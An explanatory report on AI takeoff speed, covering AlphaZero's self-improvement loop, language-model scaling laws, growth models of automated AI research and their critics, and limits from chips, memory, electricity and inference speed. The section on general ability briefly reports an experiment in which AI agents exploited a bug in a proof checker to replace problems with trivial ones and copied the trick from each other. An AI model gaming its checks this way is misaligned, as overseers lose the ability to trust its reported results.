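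The better guide to AGI depends on how AGI arrives. If a training run produces AGI using a method that still has room to improve, the system could pass human level before anyone has finished testing it. If every gain requires new ideas from researchers, AI could spend years between the level of the typical human and that of the best human.

### The loop of search and learning

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero improve by repeating a cycle:

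1. A neural network looks at a position. It gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win.
2. A search uses those numbers to explore promising lines of play. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, and AlphaZero ran 800.
3. The program chooses its move from the search results, which are usually better than the network's own first guess.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result.
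5. The better network guides the next search, which finds better moves still.

Without the search, the 40-day network had a rating of only 3,055, more than 2,000 points below the full program and slightly below AlphaGo Fan. The search corrects the network's quick judgements by looking ahead, and training builds those corrections into the network's later judgements.

AlphaZero's self-improvement was limited. Genewein and colleagues compare it to human culture rather than genetic evolution, because each generation learns from what the last one produced while the underlying design stays the same. AlphaZero never rewrote its learning algorithm, so its improvement doesn't show that an AI can keep finding better designs for itself, which the research route requires.

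Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, pointed out that both programs improved very little late in training. Chollet had said that self-improving systems level off, and these did, but far above the best humans. They may have levelled off more because their networks were too small than because the games were difficult. From experiments on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros estimated that networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better with the same training time, but they warned that the pattern might not carry over to Go or chess.

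The cycle needs conditions that few real problems meet. DeepMind gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules. According to the methods section of the 2017 paper, the program used them to simulate the position after each sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score the result. Every game therefore ended with an indisputable result.

AlphaGo Zero could also practise quickly, playing 4.9 million games in three days. If each game had instead been a day-long experiment, a thousand laboratories working at once would have needed more than thirteen years to finish. A simulator removes that wait, but only where someone knows the rules well enough to write one.

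The cycle also produces narrow skill. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Although the training method was general, the programs therefore show what can happen above human level only in one domain at a time.

### Trading training for thinking time

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how computation affects the performance of this kind of system. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex can be played on a board of any size. An existing program plays perfectly on boards up to nine by nine, so Jones could measure how far each model fell short of perfect play.

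On every board, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points, until the models reached perfect play. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven. The performance curves were smooth throughout, although Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, as it might if a model suddenly discovered a key insight.

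Whether these returns diminish depends on the scale. In rating points they diminish steeply, because each further 500 points takes ten times as much computation as the last. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that a rating is a logarithm of playing strength, and that strength follows a power law in computation. On the usual Elo formula, 500 points multiply the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about 18, so the odds grow faster than the computation and the returns increase. Chalmers and Bostrom met the same dependence on scale when they tried to measure intelligence.

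Jones also varied how much compute the models used before each move. He found that a model trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth as much compute per move, down to the point where it hardly searched at all. In Epoch AI's formula, output is proportional to $I \cdot T^{c}$, where $I$ is the compute used to run a model and $T$ is the compute used to train it. Jones's result corresponds to a $c$ of about 1.2, close to Epoch AI's suggested value of 1. This agreement is encouraging, although a board game is very different from the economy.

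This is some support for the direct route, because more time or a faster computer can make a model of fixed design play like a better-trained one. But each model's strength rose with thinking time and then levelled off, so a weak model given a very long time to think remained weaker than a good one.

AlphaZero's match with Stockfish supports the same conclusion. Stockfish examined about 70 million chess positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, nearly 900 times fewer, yet AlphaZero won because its network was much better at choosing which positions to examine. This slightly weakens the case that speed alone would lead to superintelligence, and supports the case that better designs could.

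### Scaling laws for language models

In the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next piece of a text rather than to beat an opponent. The *loss* measures how bad their predictions are. It is low when a model gives a high probability to what actually comes next.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. With a sensible choice of model size and enough data, it followed

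$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on training. The pattern held while computation grew by eight orders of magnitude. The depth and width of the network hardly mattered in comparison with its overall size.

An exponent of 0.05 is very small. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the computation cuts the loss by 29%, and halving it takes about a million times as much computation. Returns also diminish in absolute terms. If the loss starts at 4, the first tenfold increase removes 0.44, the next 0.39 and the one after that 0.35.

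But these returns are measured in loss, which is a poor guide to usefulness, partly because it averages over everything in a text, most of which is easy to predict or unimportant. Suppose one word in a hundred is the answer to a hard question, and a model raises the probability it assigns to the right answer from 1% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by only 0.045, which is less than 2% of a loss of 2.5.

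Another reason is that some of the loss can never go away, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore includes a floor in the general form of the law. If the floor is 1.5, a fall from 2 to 1.75 cuts the total loss by only an eighth but the avoidable loss by half. The same text treats scaling laws as models that fit a particular range, with slopes that can differ outside it. Kaplan and colleagues expected their own curve to flatten eventually.

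The scaling law does not guarantee that ability grows quickly. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that the chance of a mistake at each step falls in proportion to the loss. Ten times as much computation would then let a model complete tasks with only about 12% more steps at the same rate of success. But the scaling law is also compatible with models suddenly mastering hard questions, so researchers have to measure abilities directly to find out which is closer to the truth.

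Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages and tested them on other sources too, including books and Wikipedia. The loss was somewhat higher on those sources, but it fell roughly in step with the loss on web pages. Increasing scale therefore made the models better at several kinds of text at once. This bears on Hanson's doubt about whether intelligence is one thing, and is modest evidence against the idea that each skill must improve separately. The evidence is only modest because predicting a book is much more like predicting a web page than chemistry is like diplomacy.

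### What general ability has instead of a score

Board games show that AI can improve past human level when it can practise easily and every attempt can be scored by the rules. Scaling laws show that more computation makes a general-purpose system steadily better at predicting what people write. Neither result shows whether a general-purpose system would keep improving after people can no longer show it how, which is the most important question here.

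Predicting human text is an awkward target for a system meant to surpass humans, since a perfect predictor would also reproduce people's mistakes. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of a better target the "Evaluation Problem". Solving it would require feedback that is fast and plentiful, covers general intelligence rather than a few separate tasks, and still works when the answers are beyond human experts, and nobody has designed such feedback.

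One suggested partial solution is modelled on AlphaZero. A language model could use extra computation to produce better answers than it normally gives, and the next model could train on those answers, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. However, it is hard to tell which answers are better. When developers repeatedly train models on their own unfiltered output, performance can stall or get worse. AlphaZero avoids this in Go because the rules determine who wins, and bad moves lose games.

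Later systems combine both methods, learning to predict text and also training extensively on artificial tasks with rewards. By 2026 they were producing a lot of new mathematics, much of it in a form that a proof checker can verify. Mathematics is about as similar to Go as any serious subject, but even there the feedback can fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents worked on increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. The rules of Go fit into a short program, which leaves much less room for such bugs.

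## 2023–2025: growth models of automated AI research and their critics

The research route to superintelligence depends on how quickly AI researchers would find better methods. Board games and scaling laws show what AI gains from more computation, but not how quickly this would happen. From 2023 onwards, forecasters and economists studied this speed with an equation that the economist Charles Jones had introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in the whole economy.

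Let $A$ be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of computation. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many copies of an AI, $A$ has doubled. Its growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers work side by side. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each doubling of $A$ cuts the growth that the same researchers can achieve by 29%.

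While people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AIs can do all of it, $R$ depends on $A$, because on a fixed set of chips every doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. Putting $A$ in place of $R$ gives

$$\text{growth rate} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth therefore speeds up only if the returns parameter $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1. Yudkowsky's 1996 series is the special case in which $\lambda$ is 1 and each doubling takes $2^{\beta}$ times as much thinking as the one before.

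With $\lambda$ at 0.6, each doubling of $A$ raises the growth rate by about 7% if $\beta$ is 0.5 and lowers it by about 13% if $\beta$ is 0.8. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a month.

| $\beta$ (with $\lambda$ = 0.6) | $r$ | Change in growth rate per doubling | Months for ten doublings | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | +7% | 7.5 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 1 | none | 10 | 12 |
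| 0.8 | 0.75 | −13% | 20 | 7 |

Twenty-three doublings multiply efficiency by about eight million, and seven multiply it by 128. So small differences in the exponents greatly change the result if nothing else interferes for a year. But the first few doublings come at a similar pace in all three cases, so it would be hard to tell early on which case was occurring.

### Estimates of r from past research

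Researchers can estimate $r$ before research is automated. If research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) tried to estimate $r$ for several kinds of software.

Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish. They had 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024, and they measured research effort by the number of test games that volunteers' computers completed each day. For each of the other fields, they had only one average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by counting the people who published papers.

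| Field | Period | Central estimate of $r$ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the range for logic solvers is entirely above 1, and logic solvers have little in common with modern AI.

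The chess data also give a reason to distrust the other four estimates. For Stockfish, dividing the two growth rates gives an $r$ of 2.4, almost three times the figure from the full data. With only one data point per field, the more careful method mostly gives results close to simple division, such as 1.44 instead of 1.45 for computer vision. If division overstated $r$ for vision by the same factor as for chess, the true value would be about 0.5.

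The number of authors is also a questionable measure of research effort. In a new field, the number of people working on the best systems can grow much faster than the number who publish, and if effort grows faster than the author count suggests, $r$ is lower. Bloom and colleagues' work on whether ideas are getting harder to find has the same measurement problem. When Erdil and colleagues reanalysed its figures for the American economy, they could not rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

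Other modellers have used these estimates anyway because they lack better ones. *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation would affect the economy, uses 1.25 as its default for software and allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in the underlying exponent.

### How likely and how large an explosion would be

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 covered all the inputs to AI progress, including chip research and growing spending on chips. It also covered the period in which AIs can do some research tasks but not others. Davidson's later work with two co-authors focused on what happens after full automation if the chip supply stays fixed.

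Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They expected full automation to shorten the doubling time to perhaps a month or two, since the chips that trained the system could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They also allowed that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

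Their best guess for $r$ was between 1 and 4, higher than most of the measured values because new software also makes AI more capable, not just cheaper. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing quickly. They concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was "at least decently likely", but that nobody could be confident either way.

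Training a new leading model takes months, which could also slow progress. Eth and Davidson replied that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes thirty times as efficient, a developer can cut training time to a third and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They therefore expected retraining to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

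Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to quantify the whole process. In their scenario, a company replaces each of its researchers with thirty equally capable AIs, each thinking thirty times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much labour. In their simple model, half of research input is computation for experiments, so the thirtyfold gain in speed makes progress $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5, times as fast. The thirtyfold gain in numbers makes it only $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8, times as fast, because parallel workers duplicate effort. Together, the two gains make progress 15 times as fast. Interviews with AI researchers gave figures between 10 and 28. Since weaker AIs would already have made some of the easy improvements, Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

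Whether progress then speeds up further depends on $r$. They started from the computer-vision estimate and adjusted it five times:

| Consideration | Median $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
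| No larger machines on which to find easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

The estimated range for $r$ is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60% chance that it starts above 1. But several of the adjustments behind this estimate are guesses, and changing any one of them could move the median below 1. One adjustment doubles the estimate to account for more capable models, based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the median would be 0.6.

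Software cannot improve forever, so Davidson and Houlden also had to estimate its limit. They estimated that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in thirty years of learning, and assumed that training the first fully automated researcher would take $10^{28}$. On those figures, AI training could become ten thousand times as efficient before it matched human learning. Better data and learning algorithms might then make it much more efficient than the brain. They estimated the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which is the least certain number in the model. They acknowledge that these gains would be much bigger than any on record, and their largest historical example is a hundredfold gain over three years.

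In thousands of simulated futures with different values for these quantities, about 60% contained a year with at least three years' worth of AI progress, measured at the recent combined pace of improvements in software and computing power. About 20% contained a year with at least ten years' worth. Three years separated GPT-2, which produced mostly incoherent text, from ChatGPT, so three years' worth of progress starting from systems that already match human researchers would be a large advance. Six years' worth would be roughly a million-fold rise in effective compute. They cite a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, that a rise of this size could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million that are far more capable and think four times as fast.

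"Explosion" may be too strong a word for the typical result. The model assumes that $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and each doubling after that takes longer than the last. In such a case, most of the extra progress comes from the initial speed-up, and the feedback loop contributes modestly.

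### Research that needs experiments

The simple equation treats research effort as labour alone, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. Suppose that labour $L$ and experiment computation $C$ contribute equally:

$$R = L^{0.5}\,C^{0.5}$$

If $C$ is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises $R$ by only 41%, which halves the effective $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 0.3. With $\beta$ at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency then slows growth by 13% instead of speeding it up by 7%. For growth to speed up, $\beta$ would have to be below 0.3.

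This also means that past data can exaggerate $r$. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* supports this with rough figures from AI laboratories. According to the forum's summary of the post, experiment computation grew at a rate of about 1.3, research labour at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1. Dividing software growth by labour growth gives an $r$ of 1.3, which looks explosive. But if computation counts for two-thirds of research input, the combined input grew at about 1.15, so returns to both inputs together were just under 1. If only labour can grow, $r$ is a third of that, or about 0.3. Davidson and Houlden lowered $r$ to allow for fixed computation, but only from 4 to 3, arguing that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs and that companies can't run many more of those than before.

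The formula for $R$ also makes an assumption about how easily labour can substitute for computation, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. The formula assumes $\sigma = 1$, so 900 times as much labour gives 30 times as much research effort. If the two inputs start out equally important and $\sigma$ is 2, the same labour gives about 240 times as much. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it gives slightly less than twice as much, and no amount of labour could more than double research effort.

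If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the original condition applies and $r$ need only exceed 1.

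They tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 company-years of data from between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If a company responds to such a change by using much more computation per employee, that suggests computation and researchers are good substitutes.

With this approach, they estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, well above 1. They then repeated the analysis, but measured experiments by how many the company could run at close to the size of its largest training run, and the estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace these experiments at all.

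The results differ because the price of computation fell relative to wages, while leading models grew so much larger that near-frontier experiments became more expensive.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. The companies don't publish how much computation they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this assumption could badly distort the second analysis because it fixes the number of large experiments. The first estimate is not very stable either, since $\sigma$ falls to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when the price of computation is calculated another way.

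Whitfill and Wu's paper is more useful for showing that the disagreement depends on how large experiments need to be. If small experiments are good enough, better software allows more of them on the same chips, and the loop can continue. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, better software doesn't help, because it makes the experiments and the models they have to match equally more powerful. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. This supports relying on small experiments, but in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed ability to extrapolate from them raises the level of progress without removing the bottleneck. To remove it, AIs would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

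*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers possible bottlenecks besides experiments, including human labour for any tasks that AIs can't do, computation for training and running the AIs, and data. Modellers usually study one or two bottlenecks at a time. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how quickly the number of tasks that only humans can do would have to shrink, and explicitly leaves out shortages of computation for experiments and training.

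The supply of chips would not stay fixed either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback to the software loop: progress in one field of research helps others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where output in the model becomes infinite. Bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances quickly enough, but it is very uncertain whether it will.

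Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. The loops that involve hardware have better odds but are slower, because factories take time to build.

### Thorstad's five objections

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any of these loops would keep accelerating for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he gives five reasons to reject the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to come next.

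He first argues that sustained accelerating growth is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that the population would reach infinity in 2026, but growth slowed. Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained accelerating growth is a strong assumption and that natural processes usually level off, but say nobody knows where automated AI research would level off. His objection is decisive against literal predictions of infinite growth, but has less force against a prediction of ten or twenty doublings, which computing hardware has already exceeded.

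He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with AIs doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find, and even a slight rise in difficulty becomes very large over many rounds of improvement.

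The premise is probably true, but the growth equation already accounts for it with $\beta$, and the workforce compounds too. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.5, ten doublings of efficiency make further improvement 32 times as hard. They also provide 1,024 times as many AI researchers, who together get 64 times as much done, so progress is twice as fast. Like the chip figures from Bloom and colleagues, the drug figures can't show which effect is stronger, because they measure research by humans, whose numbers don't grow when they make a discovery.

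The third objection is about bottlenecks. As in Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a process can't be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Thorstad concludes that a single bottleneck is enough to halt an intelligence explosion. Such a bottleneck would halt the acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Davidson and Houlden's model gives less than that in four simulations out of five. The objection is stronger for experiments, which could limit the speed-up to as little as a factor of two.

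He also argues that physical limits will intervene. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely creates dangerous amounts of heat, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits matter a great deal for hardware, but they don't apply directly to a loop in which software improves while the chips stay the same. That loop has its own limit, which is unknown.

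The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential growth in computation has produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. A partial reply is that the result depends on the scale used to measure performance, as it did for Elo ratings. Thorstad anticipates this and challenges his opponents to name a reasonable scale on which performance has grown exponentially.

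The growth models may not need a measure of intelligence, because $A$, the efficiency of AI, can be measured by the amount of research that a given set of chips performs. Even if every doubling of efficiency adds only a fixed amount of ability, ability still rises at an accelerating rate when $r$ is above 1, because the doublings come increasingly quickly. If $r$ is below 1, the gains in ability slow down. But the objection shows that an enormous rise in $A$ may produce a much smaller rise in what AI can do. A thousandfold gain in efficiency is about ten doublings, which on this view add ten fixed steps in ability, and nobody has shown how many such steps separate an AGI from a superintelligence.

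Thorstad also criticised the arguments in favour. Chalmers had used Turing as an example to argue that small differences in intelligence lead to large differences in what people can design. Thorstad replied that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but designed nothing comparable, so intelligence and skill at design are different. He thought Bostrom had described plausible ways for an early human-level AI to improve quickly, such as simplifying an emulated brain so that it runs faster, but had not shown that the improvements would continue for long.

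The same objection applies to the growth models. Estimates of $r$ from the past decade or two measure the returns at one stage of research, but an explosion would require returns to stay high over many orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden allow for declining returns, but they had to guess how fast the decline would be.

### If r is below 1

If $r$ is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, which counts against the research route but does not rule out rapid growth. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in ten months. They compare this with the recent yearly growth of leading AI systems from all sources, including new chips. With $\lambda$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.8, efficiency eventually grows as the fifth power of time, which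 is slower than any exponential but continues until software reaches its limit.

The direct route doesn't depend on $r$ at all. The number of copies that a company can run is

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{computation available} \times A}{\text{cost of one copy}}$$

where the cost is the effective compute that a copy uses. Even if $A$ never rises again, twice as many chips run twice as many copies.

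Research that fizzles can also help the direct route if it reduces the computing power needed to run the same AGI. When $\beta$ is 0.8, seven doublings in a year let the same chips run 128,000 copies instead of 1,000. Doing the work in DeepMind's test of superintelligence in one year would take 200,000 copies at human speed, and a moderate purchase of chips would supply the remaining 72,000. No copy would be more capable than the original, and the company would need enough chips and electricity to run them all.

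## 2024–2026: limits on chips, energy and running speed

How many copies of an AGI a company could run depends on how long three trends last. Genewein and colleagues put yearly growth in effective compute at roughly tenfold, which they get by multiplying 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. Each trend depends on different conditions to continue.

The hardware factor depends on chips continuing to improve in performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a slower rate than DeepMind does, with performance per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years, or growing 1.3-fold a year. Some of that improvement came from calculating with less precise numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, and the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so this change made chips four to eight times faster, a gain there is little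 or no room to repeat.

Spending can keep growing only while companies can pay for it. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. A $40 billion budget growing 2.5-fold a year would reach $3.9 trillion in five years, more than a tenth of the present American economy. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that investment by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow later that year. These companies can borrow, but spending still looks the most certain of the three factors to slow.

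Algorithmic progress depends on researchers continuing to find better methods, and their experiments also use chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how long it takes for the computation needed for a given level of performance to halve: six months, seven and a half months, and eight months. At these rates, algorithms become between 2.8 and 4 times as efficient each year.

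DeepMind's figures, 1.5-fold growth a year from hardware and 2.5-fold from spending, imply that new computing capacity should grow 3.75-fold a year. Epoch AI found that, across the whole industry, the capacity added each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

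### How many copies a flat budget buys

Genewein and colleagues calculate that even if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. After five years, the same money would pay for at least $4^5$, or 1,024, times as many copies.

To illustrate the direct route, suppose the first AGI costs $1,000 for every hour of human work it does, and a company spends $10 billion a year running it. This buys ten million hours, the work of 5,000 full-time people. The same budget buys four times as much work each year, equivalent to 20,000 people after one year, 320,000 after three and about five million after five. DeepMind's test of superintelligence calls for 200,000 years of work, which the company would have enough copies to do in a single year by the third year, without increasing its annual budget. However, even with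 more chips, copies of a median human might not be able to do expert work, and if output grows as the square root of group size, a thousand times as many copies would produce only about 32 times as much.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. This assumes that each year the chips available for running AI multiply by 2.5 and the cost of a given ability falls tenfold. In proportional terms, about half the gap between 25-fold and 4-fold growth comes from assuming that spending keeps growing, and the other half from assuming that costs fall faster. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, AI could overtake all human researchers even if improvement slowed to half its rate.

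| What is assumed to grow | Yearly growth in copies | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per dollar only, at Epoch AI's rate | 1.3× | 4× |
| Algorithms only | 3× | 243× |
| Both, with flat spending | 4× | 1,024× |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's trend at half the exponential rate | 5× | 3,125× |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's trend | 25× | 9.8 million× |

The most recent data fall between the flat-budget case and the 25-fold case. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year because of more and better hardware. If better algorithms also cut the computing power each agent needed to a third, the number of agents of a given ability could have grown about 14-fold.

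Most of the measured gain from algorithms comes from new models that match an older model's test scores at lower cost, and somebody has to design and train those models. If the AGI stays unchanged, its owner gets only the improvement in hardware and whatever engineers can save by running the same model more efficiently. With better hardware alone, the 5,000 workers become 20,000 after five years. The direct route can therefore produce a very large workforce on a flat budget only with ordinary research into efficiency, though this research need not make AI any more capable.

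### Memory, factories and electricity

Companies need more chips to increase their computing power faster than a flat budget allows. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a fast type made mostly by three companies, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand.

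Memory was probably the main bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2025. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic (the processors themselves). AI companies could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but they could not get more high-bandwidth memory that way because they were already buying nearly all of it.

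The companies that make high-bandwidth memory also make the memory in phones, cars and games consoles, so they could switch more of their production to AI. But those industries need memory too, and Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips raised memory prices for all of them in 2025. According to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*, Micron, one of the three main suppliers, has said it has already sold all the high-bandwidth memory it will make through 2026.

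Processors have also become scarce. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, described a shortage of TSMC's advanced wafers in March and noted that rental prices were rising even for chips almost two generations old. This is a problem for the hardware factor, because a buyer doesn't benefit from better chips if their price rises with demand.

New factories would relieve these shortages, but a factory usually takes two to four years to build and equip. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip gets about 1.6 times as powerful a year, nearly four times as many chips are needed after three years. Manufacturers have to commit the money before they know whether anyone will buy the chips. They would face the same construction delay in meeting a sudden rise in demand, such as the arrival of AGI might cause.

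Electricity is a slower constraint. The world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia's B200 chip of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, an improvement of about a third each year. If computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency by a third, power use grows 1.9-fold a year and reaches about 250 gigawatts after five years, roughly half of average US electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. At those prices, the extra 240 gigawatts would cost about $9 trillion to build, so funding might well limit growth before electricity does.

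None of these limits weakens the flat-budget case much. Energy efficiency has improved about as fast as cost-effectiveness, so a company that spends the same amount on chips every year adds about the same power demand every year. Shortages threaten the 25-fold trend much more than the fourfold one.

### How fast one copy can think

More chips can run more copies of a model, but they don't make each copy proportionately faster. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chips have to fetch the model's numbers from memory. Based on figures in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can read about 13 trillion 16-bit numbers a second. If a model has 250 billion numbers and uses all of them for every token, the server can produce about 50 tokens a second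 for one user, compared with about three a second for human speech.

However, the same server could do the arithmetic for about 300 tokens in the time it takes to read those numbers once. It can therefore serve about 300 copies at nearly the same speed as one, setting aside the memory each copy needs for its own work. This partly reverses the earlier conclusion that an owner with a fixed supply of chips should prefer a few fast copies to many slow ones. Fast copies get more done as a group, but each slow copy takes up far less of today's hardware.

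Spreading a model over more servers speeds it up, because each server has less to read, but only until the delays between steps become the main limit. Starting a calculation on a chip takes about 4.5 microseconds, and passing the result between chips takes a similar time, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow nine microseconds for each step that must wait for the previous one. Their standard model has 100 blocks of two such steps, so a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds however many chips are used. This caps the speed at about 550 tokens a second, or somewhat under 200 times the speed of speech.

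Speech is a crude measure, because people think faster than they talk and models often write thousands of tokens to solve a problem that a person sees at a glance. Developers can also raise the cap by using a shallower model, which has fewer steps, or by having a small model predict several tokens for the large one to check all at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think that better connections might reduce the delay tenfold with anything like present technology. Even then, a model of this shape would write less than two thousand times as fast as a person speaks. Comparing transistors with neurons gives ratios in the millions, but it leaves out nearly all of this delay.

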